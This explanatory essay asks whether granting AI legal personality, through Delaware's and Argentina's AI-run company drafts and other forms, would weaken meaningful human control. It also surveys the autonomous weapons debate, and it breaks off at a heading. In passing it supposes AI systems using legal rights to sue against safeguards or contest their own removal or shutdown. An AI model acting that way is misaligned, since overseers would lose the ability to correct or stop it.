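# Whether Granting Legal Personality to AI Would Undermine Meaningful Human Control in International Norms

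## Background: legal persons, international norms and the argument in outline

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Human beings, companies, associations and states have it, but no AI system does yet. Some lawmakers and scholars want to recognise AI systems as legal persons, or to let them run companies, which are already legal persons. International texts on autonomous weapons and on AI in general require or recommend that people keep control of AI systems and answer for what those systems do. Critics of AI personality argue that recognising AI systems as legal persons would undermine those texts.

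The question is practical in 2026 because lawmakers are drafting company laws for AI while states negotiate on autonomous weapons. In Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, a draft bill would let AI agents manage a new type of company. Nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Argentina's senators were debating a company-law reform with a similar aim in June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). On 21 November, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the weapons negotiations take place, gave their expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous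 weapons* (2026) reported. A company statute could therefore take effect while the weapons text is still a draft.

### What a legal person is

A company that runs a bakery owns the ovens, signs the lease on the shop and owes the staff their wages. A customer who falls ill from the bread sues the company, not the shareholders. If every shareholder sells out, the lease and the lawsuit continue. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) traces the modern form of this arrangement to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Brakel wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI.

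The 1897 English case *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* shows how far the law separates a company from its owners. Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares; his wife and five of his children held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. The House of Lords refused, holding that the company was a person in its own right and that the debts belonged to it.

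Separation of this kind can work as a liability shield, a legal arrangement that protects an entity's owners or makers from having to pay for harm it causes. But an entity can be a legal person without such a shield. A Scottish partnership is a legal person, yet its partners must pay its debts if it cannot. A legislature could likewise recognise AI systems as legal persons without shielding anyone from liability.

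Most legal systems treat anything that is not a legal person as an object, which has no rights or duties. If a car's brakes fail, the injured driver claims against the manufacturer, and if a dog bites someone, the victim claims against the owner. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question classes AI systems as objects. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

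Harm is easiest to trace to a person when the object that caused it is predictable and under someone's control. Alexander and colleagues point out that AI systems often act in ways nobody foresaw, and that some scholars therefore see a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system causes harm but a court could not fairly hold any person responsible. One argument for AI personality is that it would fill this gap by supplying a defendant.

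### Natural and juridical persons

In law, a natural person is a human being, and a juridical person is a non-human legal person created by law, such as a company or an association. Alexander and colleagues write that the law recognises natural persons, who exist whether or not any statute mentions them, but constitutes juridical persons. A legislature can therefore create a juridical person, decide what it may own or sign, and abolish it again. It does not have this freedom with human beings, because their basic rights come from being human.

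Nearly all existing juridical persons are groups of people. A real exception would matter for AI because it would be a precedent for a legal person that contains no humans. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) counts a river in New Zealand and temples in India as non-human entities that have received legal personality. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in the river cases is an organisation, tied to a group of humans, with rights and duties concerning the river, while the river itself remains an object. If this reading is right, the river cases are a weaker precedent for AI personality than they appear.

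Chesterman also distinguishes two reasons for granting legal personality. The instrumental reason is that treating an entity as a person makes it easier to trade with or sue. The inherent reason is the entity's own moral worth. He thinks neither reason is strong enough yet for AI. He writes that most legal systems could grant personality to AI systems, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. The argument about human control applies whichever reason a legislature has, because it concerns the effects of recognition.

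### Personality and norms at the international level

Legal personality always exists under a particular legal system. A company registered in Delaware is a person under Delaware law, and other countries' courts will normally accept it as one. Similarly, Chesterman expects that if one state recognised an AI system as a person, other states would probably accept it as one too.

International legal personality is a separate status, the capacity to hold rights and duties directly under international law. States have it, and so do some international organisations. In 1949, after gunmen had killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem, the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations could claim compensation in its own name for harm to its agents. Individuals and companies have a much narrower standing. Courts can try a person for war crimes under international law, and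 some investment treaties let a company bring a claim against a state, but neither can join the CCW. An AI-managed company, one whose managing decisions an AI system makes, would be in the same position. Delaware or Argentina could make it a legal person under domestic law without making it a party to any treaty. It would affect international norms indirectly, by changing who answers to whom inside a state.

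Those norms differ in how firmly they bind. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, and a state cannot use its own statutes to excuse a breach. Customary rules arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Such a rule binds every state, whether or not it has signed a treaty, unless the state persistently objected while the rule was forming. Much of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states both by treaty and by custom. Soft law consists of declarations, recommendations and principles that states adopt without binding themselves. A state that ignores a soft-law text breaks no legal obligation but may harm its reputation, and drafters often borrow the wording of such texts for later treaties and statutes. Negotiators can also leave the choice of form until late. Jurist reports that the CCW's members have yet to decide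 between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework for autonomous weapons.

### The argument in five premises

Critics of AI personality seldom set out their case step by step. Assembled from its parts, it has five premises, the last of which draws the conclusion:

1. International norms require human control over AI systems and human responsibility for what those systems do.
2. Control has force because people answer for outcomes.
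3. Legal personality would create a non-human party that can bear duties or hold rights.
4. That party would displace people and not merely join them.
5. So recognition would undermine the norms.

Premise 1 rests on two related requirements. The first, usually called meaningful human control in the weapons debate, is that people must understand and influence an autonomous system enough to direct its effects and answer for them. The second is its civilian counterpart, human oversight, under which people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. The general idea has broad support. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), told the UN Security Council in November that the conduct of hostilities must stay within the limits of human control, whatever the weapon or technology. But a call for a rule has less force than a rule, so the premise is safest as a claim about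 what many texts require or recommend, with varying force.

The second premise is that people obey rules partly because they can be held responsible for breaking them. An officer who may face prosecution has a reason to learn what a weapon will do before using it, and an airline that must pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to check the chatbot. Blycha and colleagues make this point using company law. A company acts through its directors, its officers can be personally liable, and this link to identifiable humans is part of what allows the state to enforce the law against companies. The state cannot enforce the law against an AI system in the same way, because "you cannot put an AI system in jail". But responsibility after the event is only one support for control. A regulator can also demand a working stop function or refuse a licence, regardless of who pays damages later. Taking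 responsibility away from people would therefore weaken control without necessarily removing it.

Legal personality creates a new bearer of rights or duties almost by definition, but the definition does not specify which rights and duties. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) follows the legal theorist Visa Kurki in treating personhood as a functional legal construct rather than a metaphysical property, so a legislature can fit it to a purpose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a company made up of AI systems instead of humans and treats the extent of its powers as a matter of policy design. An entity that can only pay compensation out of an insurance fund would satisfy premise 3, and so would one that can go to court to prevent its own shutdown.

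Giving an AI system legal duties may also weaken human control by letting people escape blame, while giving it rights may do so by taking away people's power to intervene. Brakel expects, for example, that AI systems with free-speech rights would sue over even modest safeguards, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content, and would win some of the cases.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. After a crash, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay in its place, which is worthless to the victim if the car owns nothing. Company law shows that a new legal person need not displace the people behind it, since a company and its officers can both be liable. Chesterman replies that the comparison fails because people can trace a company's decisions back to humans but often cannot do so with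 an AI system. That is a good reason to expect displacement where a statute doesn't say who else is liable, but a weaker one where it does. The Argentine bill, for example, requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). Displacement therefore depends on the terms of the law and how well courts enforce them, not on personality alone.

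The reasoning also has a gap, because it works only if the responsibility that moves is the same responsibility that the norms require. A statute that shifts compensation for road accidents from manufacturers to AI systems, for example, would not change a military commander's criminal liability. Evidence that responsibility is displaced in one branch of the law is therefore not enough to show that it is displaced in another.

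### Three senses of "undermine"

Even if the first four premises hold, the conclusion could mean several things. Suppose an international norm requires every operator of an AI system to appoint a person who can stop it.

Recognizing AI systems as legal persons might contradict the norm. For example, a state could pass a statute giving AI systems an enforceable right to keep running, so that the appointed person may not lawfully stop them. No operator could then comply with both the statute and the norm. Finding such a contradiction requires comparing the two texts, and only a fairly generous grant of rights would produce one.

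Recognition might instead leave the norm formally satisfied but without effect. For example, one employee could be the appointed person for four hundred AI-managed companies and be unable to follow the business of any of them. Each company would have a human on file, but no human would be in control. The wording of the statute may be faultless in such a case, so the evidence has to come from how much the appointed people know, how much time they have, and whether they ever step in.

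The remaining possibility is that recognition weakens the incentives to follow the norm. Even if the appointed person is competent and the stop function works, the owners now stand to lose only the money they put into the company. Some of them will spend less on supervision, because it costs as much as before while carelessness costs them less. A government that hopes to attract AI-managed companies may also lose interest in a strict treaty. How far these incentives would weaken is hard to measure in advance, since there is no AI legal person to observe and the nearest evidence comes from the history of limited companies.

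The legal force of the norm affects which of these charges is serious. A statute that contradicts a treaty puts the state in breach, but a government can openly accept a contradiction with soft law because it breaches no legal obligation. Loss of effect and weaker incentives can do damage in either case, and they are harder to notice because a state can keep endorsing the norm in public while its company law weakens it.

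## Forms of legal personality that AI could be given

A legislature that wanted to make AI a legal person would have to choose which form of personality to grant. Proposals range from a compensation fund with a legal name to a status like a human being's, and some would not make the AI system itself a person. They differ in who makes decisions, who can intervene and who pays for harm.

### Personality as a bundle

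Legal personality is a bundle of capacities: owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued, being punished and being protected from harm. These often come together, but lawmakers and judges have long granted them separately. A newborn can inherit a house but cannot sell it, while a company can sell a house but cannot vote or be imprisoned. In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901, the House of Lords allowed a railway company to sue a trade union in the union's own name, although the union was not a corporation.

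Kurki's *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) sorts the capacities of legal persons into passive ones, such as owning property, which an infant can have, and active ones, such as making contracts and being held responsible for wrongs. For human control, it matters more whether a capacity lets other people act against the AI system, for example by suing it, or lets the system, or someone speaking for it, act against other people. An AI system that can only be a defendant has no legal means of resisting its operator, but one that owns its servers might have some.

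The capacities also depend on one another. To pay damages, an AI system needs a bank account, and opening one requires the capacity to make contracts. If the bank loses the money, someone must be able to sue it. A legislature that only wanted to compensate victims could therefore end up granting AI systems most of the legal capacities of a company. It can avoid this by leaving the money in an insurance policy or a fund that people run.

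Alexander and colleagues doubt that lawmakers can divide the bundle of rights and duties as they like. They argue that hybrid statuses will probably make the law less coherent, and that lawmakers will have to choose whether to treat an advanced AI system as an object, something like a company, or something like a human being. Children and trade unions have long had partial statuses, but a child normally grows into full status and a union consists of full legal persons, so neither example proves that a permanent partial status would work for software.

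### A person that exists to pay damages

The best-known proposal for AI personality was one of the narrowest. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

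Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Under such a scheme, the robot would have an entry in a public register, linked to a fund or an insurance policy. The pedestrian would claim against the robot and collect from the fund, without having to prove whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the owner had made the mistake. People would still have to pay into the fund, and the robot would gain no control over its own work. Whether the pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer is a separate choice. Parliament's list of options included limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund, which would have partly shielded them from liability. The same resolution placed responsibility with humans, not robots, at least for the time being.

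In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter to the Commission. They rejected the premise that nobody could prove liability for the acts of a self-learning robot, which they thought came from overestimating what robots could do. They argued that a status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with European human rights law. They also argued that a status modelled on companies would not work, because a company needs people to represent and direct it, and that a trust, in which one party manages property for another, would still need a human trustee as a last resort.

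The letter's technical point is now dated. Quinn describes Andon Market, an experimental shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, where an AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. But a legislature can deal with unpredictable systems without creating a new legal person, by making operators liable for harm regardless of fault. In 2019, an expert group set up by the Commission similarly found that personality was unnecessary for purposes of liability, because existing persons could and should answer for the harm.

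By 20 October 2020, Parliament itself no longer saw a need for legal personality for AI. Its resolution of that date on civil liability called it unnecessary because harm from an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. Parliament recommended that operators of high-risk systems be liable without proof of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, with compulsory insurance. Neither resolution had the force of law, and in 2017 Parliament had only asked for a study, so it was dropping an option it had never adopted as policy. EU legislation has since taken a similar approach. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for its defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

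Legal personality limited to paying damages poses the least threat to human control, because it gives the AI no rights to assert against its operator. However, the operator could become less careful if a fund held by the AI pays damages in the operator's place.

### Companies that AI systems manage

An AI-managed company achieves a similar result. The AI system replaces the directors and exercises the company's legal capacities without having any of its own.

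Some owners might already be able to let an AI agent run a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, cite a 2023 *Science* essay co-written by Nay, which argued that nothing in the law of several US states clearly prevents this. They argue that a ban would fail and that a dedicated legal form gives victims a definite party to sue. Without such a form, they expect autonomous businesses to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay founded Norm Ai, the company that leads Delaware's public-private partnership on the proposal, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Their claim about offshore migration is a forecast, but readers can check the draft to see whether it gives victims a definite party to sue.

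### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (draft of 2 June 2026) would create a type of company that can operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state may waive some of its rules. Each company would have a single owner (the "member") and an AI agent as its manager. The agent "manages the business and affairs" of the company and must keep a signed record of every action it takes. If the company loses its AI manager, the owner must designate another within 30 days and run the business until then.

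The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". A company under this law would therefore, by design, lack the continuous supervision that some versions of human oversight require. Its direct owner would not be a human being either. The general chapter on these companies allows an individual to own one, but the sandbox admits only applicants that are themselves Delaware entities, such as corporations. The applicant names an individual to deal with the supervisor, and the owner designates another, the "member representative", to act for it. No clause requires either individual to monitor the AI's decisions, although the committee that admits applicants must check that each applicant has a sufficient plan to monitor and terminate the test.

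The owner nevertheless keeps strong powers. It can dissolve the company at any time, inspect all of its records, and change the agent's structure, abilities and training. Before admission, it must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent. Only the owner can start a lawsuit in the company's name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company could sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft does not give the agent this power. The difference matters for human control because an AI manager that could go to court could contest decisions about the business, possibly including its own removal.

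The draft does not make the AI agent a general legal person, because the term "person" includes an AI agent only "when used with respect to the manager". The operating agreement, which is the company's internal constitution, binds the agent, but only the company and the owner can enforce it. The draft also creates two presumptions that help plaintiffs. The agent and the company are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or can derive, and the agent is presumed to intend the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A customer who alleges fraud would therefore not have to prove what happened inside a neural network.

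The rules on who pays are less clear. In general, only the company is liable for its debts. The owner loses this protection if it uses the company for fraud or for a wilful violation of the law, which the draft defines to include conduct the owner should have known was illegal. The owner also loses it by letting the company do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. The protection against claims that the company was merely the owner's instrument or agent applies only if the company had adequate capital when it acted.

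Adequate capital means, among other things, that the company's assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State is to set. The owner must add money as needed to maintain that margin, and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose a company with $500,000 owes victims $3 million for damage it caused. Read literally, the duty to add money would require the owner to put in more than $2.5 million, which comes close to unlimited liability. But under another clause, ownership alone does not make the owner liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails. If the duty to add money prevails, the owner has less protection than a shareholder in an ordinary company. If the limit on liability prevails, victims of a large accident can collect only what the company has, unless one of the exceptions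 applies.

The Secretary of State, or a designee, runs the sandbox and has wide powers over it. This supervisor can immediately suspend an owner's participation and order the company dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is about to break the law or harm the interests of Delaware's residents. The owner can appeal only to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve a company that is short of capital or acting unlawfully. The supervisor can demand records, and owners must report adverse events. The public would not see much of this, because the draft exempts records that owners submit from Delaware's freedom of information law.

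The trial would be small and temporary. Each test must end within 24 months and the sandbox within 30 months. A sandbox company may test its business only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, a term that excludes individuals. Luna's shop would not qualify because it sells to the public. Bystanders could still be harmed, so the draft requires applicants to describe the risks to people who do not deal with the company.

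The Delaware House of Representatives draft puts an AI system in charge of a company's daily business but leaves the power to end the company with an owner, an official and a court. On paper, this would give them strong means of stopping an AI-managed company but would do less to help them understand what it is doing.

### Argentina's bill

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would replace the country's company law and introduce "automated companies". Existing law does not envisage a company without persons, whether human beings or juridical persons represented by humans, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. Observers disagree about what the bill would change. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a news agency story, describes it as giving legal personality to artificial intelligence,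 while *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (2026) says it would give legal status to companies managed by AI alone. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, described automated companies to senators as a subtype of corporation managed by software or robots, as Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* reported.

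The government's preliminary draft supports the view that AI would run a company without becoming a person. In Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), article 3 makes the company the juridical person. Article 1 requires one or more persons to form the company and contribute to it, and article 10 requires its statutes to identify these partners as human or juridical persons. Article 14 applies to any type of company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. None of these articles gives the software property, rights or duties, so ABC Color misidentifies the juridical person.

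Article 14 defines an automated company by its lack of staff and does not mention directors, which leaves open who sits on the board. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the original bill let companies use AI systems to take administrative decisions. That bill also recognised decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run wholly or partly on blockchain software and vote through it. A DAO would be a new kind of organisation with its own chapter in the bill, and here too the legal status would belong to the organisation, not the program.

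Under article 14, the company would compensate victims from its own assets for harm that its AI systems cause, and under article 18 its partners risk only the contributions they have promised. Article 14 requires neither minimum capital nor insurance from automated companies. Stanciuc describes a human promoter with unlimited liability, but neither article 14 nor the general rules on partners mention one, so that liability would have to come from another part of the bill. However, under article 3 a court can disregard the company's separate personality when someone uses it to break the law or frustrate the rights of third parties, and the victim does not have to prove an intention to defraud. Under the same article, courts must apply this remedy restrictively.

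The power to stop an automated company is more limited than in Delaware. Its partners can presumably change the software or wind the company up, as in any company. A court can dissolve it, at a party's request or on the court's own initiative, if its main and continuing business is criminal. But article 14 does not create a special supervisor or a trial period, or require a working off switch, and article 2 bars the public registries and other authorities from issuing rules that restrict what the law allows. This fits the aim of the reform, which according to Perfil reduces state intervention in how companies organise themselves.

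In June, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reported that the minister had told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. By 19 August, however, the government had dropped its plan to allow companies without human participation and accepted that each company would need a responsible person, according to *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced the change in the Senate's General Legislation Committee.

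The value of that change depends on its details. El Día reports that Bullrich spoke of natural persons being responsible, but also said the board would need at least one juridical person competent to control the automated systems. If a juridical person is enough, a second company could fill the role, and a human would be involved only if the law required that company to act through one. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and includes rules on human responsibility and on identifying a company's real owners. The government's bill was still in the Senate committee on 20 August, with more hearings to come, and had not become law when ABC Color published its story on 27 September.

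### A status like that of human beings

None of the forms described so far gives the AI system itself any rights. Alexander and colleagues consider what would happen if the law gave it rights, and distinguish two ways the law could do this.

AI could be given either fictional personhood or legal identity. With fictional personhood, the legislature creates a juridical person associated with a particular AI system. This person could make contracts, claim free speech or sue on the system's behalf, for as long as the legislature allowed it. Legal identity would give the AI system itself a status like that of a natural person. The state would register the system, as it registers the birth of a child, and could not take away its basic rights at will. For human beings, these rights include life, due process, freedom of conscience and freedom from slavery.

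Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity for at least some future systems that are advanced enough and are distinct individuals. They judge a classification by its coherence, meaning how well it fits with the rest of the law over the long term. They think treating AI systems as objects is adequate for those of 2025 but may become untenable for very humanlike ones. Fictional personhood would then solve some problems and create others, because it is a tool for organising the affairs of people who already exist. For example, a company associated with an AI system could hold the system's earnings but would not protect the system from deletion by its owner.

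The condition that each system be a distinct individual is hard to meet. A birth certificate refers to one child, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, change it overnight or merge it with another. *How to Count AIs* starts from this difficulty and proposes using a company, whose boundaries a register can fix. With legal identity, lawmakers or courts would have to decide whether the person is the model, one running copy or something else, and how many persons there are after somebody copies the file.

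Giving AI the legal status of a natural person would depart further from present arrangements for control than the other forms would. Nobody can own a natural person, so a developer could no longer rely on ownership as a reason to retrain the system or switch it off. Courts and police could still intervene, as they do with human beings, but they would have to respect the system's rights. The system would owe its own debts, but legal identity alone would not settle whether its developer also had to pay them, since the law makes parents and employers answer for other people in some cases and not in others.

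### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. The paper calls an entity in this position a legal actor, to distinguish it from a legal person.

The proposal addresses a gap in the law. A statute against wiretapping applies only to persons, so strictly speaking an AI agent cannot violate it, even by doing exactly what it forbids. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about agents that would do anything their users wanted, which they call AI henchmen. They want developers to build agents that are loyal to their users only within the law and refuse illegal orders, above all where the stakes are high, as in government. Legal duties that apply to the agent itself would give developers a definite standard to build to. Current models can read and reason about statutes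 in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate the law into code first.

Courts cannot jail an AI agent, and fining one that owns nothing is useless. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely mainly on preventing violations, through the design of agents and through rules that keep agents out of sensitive roles unless they reliably follow the law. As a result, the duties can be only as effective as the methods for training and testing AI systems.

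The effect on human control is mixed. The user can no longer make the agent commit a crime, a power that no international norm protects, and lawmakers gain influence over what agents do. But an agent might misread the law and refuse a lawful order, perhaps an urgent one, so the user would need a way to overrule it. The agent's legal duty need not replace anyone else's. When a delivery driver runs a red light, the driver has broken the law and the employer may still have to pay. A legislature could treat an AI agent and its operator the same way.

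Delaware's draft already imposes duties without rights on a small scale, since the operating agreement binds an AI manager that cannot enforce it. This combination has an ugly precedent in the American slave codes, under which courts punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them property and the right to sue. The comparison counts against the proposal only if AI systems have interests of their own that the law ought to protect, because otherwise such duties wrong nobody.

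### Laws that rule out AI personality

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 moved in the opposite direction from Delaware by passing laws that deny personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. Under Utah's law, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. The same ban covers bodies of water, plants and the weather, which suggests that legislators were thinking of the natural environment at least as much as AI.

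Laws of this type would block electronic personhood and a status like that of human beings, but they probably would not block an AI-managed company. If a Delaware company with an AI manager opened an office in Salt Lake City, Utah would still recognize the company as a legal person. Utah's officials might refuse to apply the clause that counts the AI manager as a "person", but the company could own property and sign contracts without it. A ban on AI personhood can therefore fail to cover the form that is closest to becoming law. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would close this gap by also forbidding AI systems to serve as directors, officers or managers.

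These laws would apply less clearly to an AI that had legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a legal actor is not a legal person, but a court in Utah might find that anything with legal duties is a legal person. A legislature that wanted to impose such duties could avoid the dispute by amending the ban, since an ordinary statute does not bind later legislatures.

Delaware's plan has also drawn a congressional inquiry. Congress usually leaves company formation to the states, but a federal statute could override Delaware's.

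### The forms compared

The Delaware and Argentina entries follow the drafts described above, with Argentina's August change noted where it matters. No legislature has drafted a human-like status or a legal actor in detail, so the entries for those two forms show what the proposals imply if lawmakers add nothing to them.

| Form | Who decides | Who can intervene | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
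| Person that exists to pay damages | The robot carries out tasks that its operator sets | The owner, the operator and regulators | The electronic person, through a fund or insurance; people as well, unless the statute limits their liability |
| AI-managed company, Delaware draft | The AI manager | The owner, the Secretary of State, and the Court of Chancery on application | The company; the owner for missing capital, fraud, wilful violations or business outside the stated purpose |
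| Automated company, Argentine draft | Software in daily operation; the government now wants a responsible natural or juridical person on the board | The partners; courts, if the main business is criminal | The company; partners up to their promised contributions, unless a court disregards the company |
| Status like that of human beings, through legal identity | The AI system | Courts and public authorities, within the limits of the system's rights | The AI system; its developer only where the law provides for it |
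| Legal actor with duties and no rights | The user, except that the AI agent refuses illegal orders | The owner, the operator and regulators | The people and companies that deploy or direct the agent, which has no assets of its own |

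## What makes human control meaningful

Delaware's draft lets an owner dissolve an AI-managed company at any time but does not require anyone to monitor the AI manager. Whether this counts as human control depends on what control requires. The most detailed answers come from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have tried since 2013 to explain what makes human control "meaningful".

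### Origin of the phrase

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less firm. A 2011 note considered an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a human. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the control system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

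In April, *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British NGO that works to prevent harm from weapons, asked the government to explain its promise. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some limits on an autonomous weapon's mission. If such limits counted as human control, the promise would exclude no weapons. Article 36 therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which it said requires at least three things. Operators and planners must have information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular target was suggested. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

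The restriction to individual attacks matters because a weapon might carry out several attacks on one mission. Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful if each of those attacks needs its own timely look at the target and its surroundings. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's instructions.

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates back at least to an article on robotic warfare from 2001–2002, which Amoroso and Tamburrini cite in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*. They credit the NGO Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate.

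### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 listed requirements without a theory of why those were the right ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their actions. On that account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a stranger needs help in the street sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive a condition for meaningful human control from each of the two requirements.

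The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts. The test is how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander wants to attack a building only if no children are inside. A targeting system tracks the facts if it would detect children when they were inside and would not detect any when they were absent. It tracks the commander's reasons if it would also hold fire when children were inside. The system must be reliable enough for its purpose, but it need not be infallible.

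A good record does not prove that a system passes this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that has hit only military vehicles in trials might likewise be responding to some feature that a school bus could share.

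The reasons a system tracks must be human, but they need not be the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, even if its passenger would rather ignore them. The reasons also need not be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and therefore culpable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can perfectly track proximal reasons, such as an immediate instruction, while failing to track the more distant aims behind them.

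The tracing condition requires that at least one human who helps to design or use the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

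The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but no one who could foresee the harm feels obliged to prevent it. The tracking and tracing conditions have since become a standard starting point, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) presents them as the practical framework for meaningful human control.

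### Three jobs for human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ask what human control is for. They derive a necessary role for humans from each of three common objections to autonomous weapons.

The first objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot comply with humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Systems built with machine learning can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice, so human control must guard against failure. The second objection is that nobody may be criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and everyone from the programmer to the commander could claim to have played a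 limited role, so human control must provide someone accountable. The third objection is that leaving decisions about life and death to a machine violates human dignity, so human control must ensure that a moral agent rather than an artificial one makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

The amount of control that these jobs require varies with the weapon's mission, its surroundings and its abilities. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

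1. A human selects the targets and initiates every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a human supervises and can abort the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks targets in line with goals that humans set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

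They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions. A ship's defence against incoming missiles, for instance, might operate at level 4, since no human could choose targets fast enough. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

### The loop, oversight and responsibility

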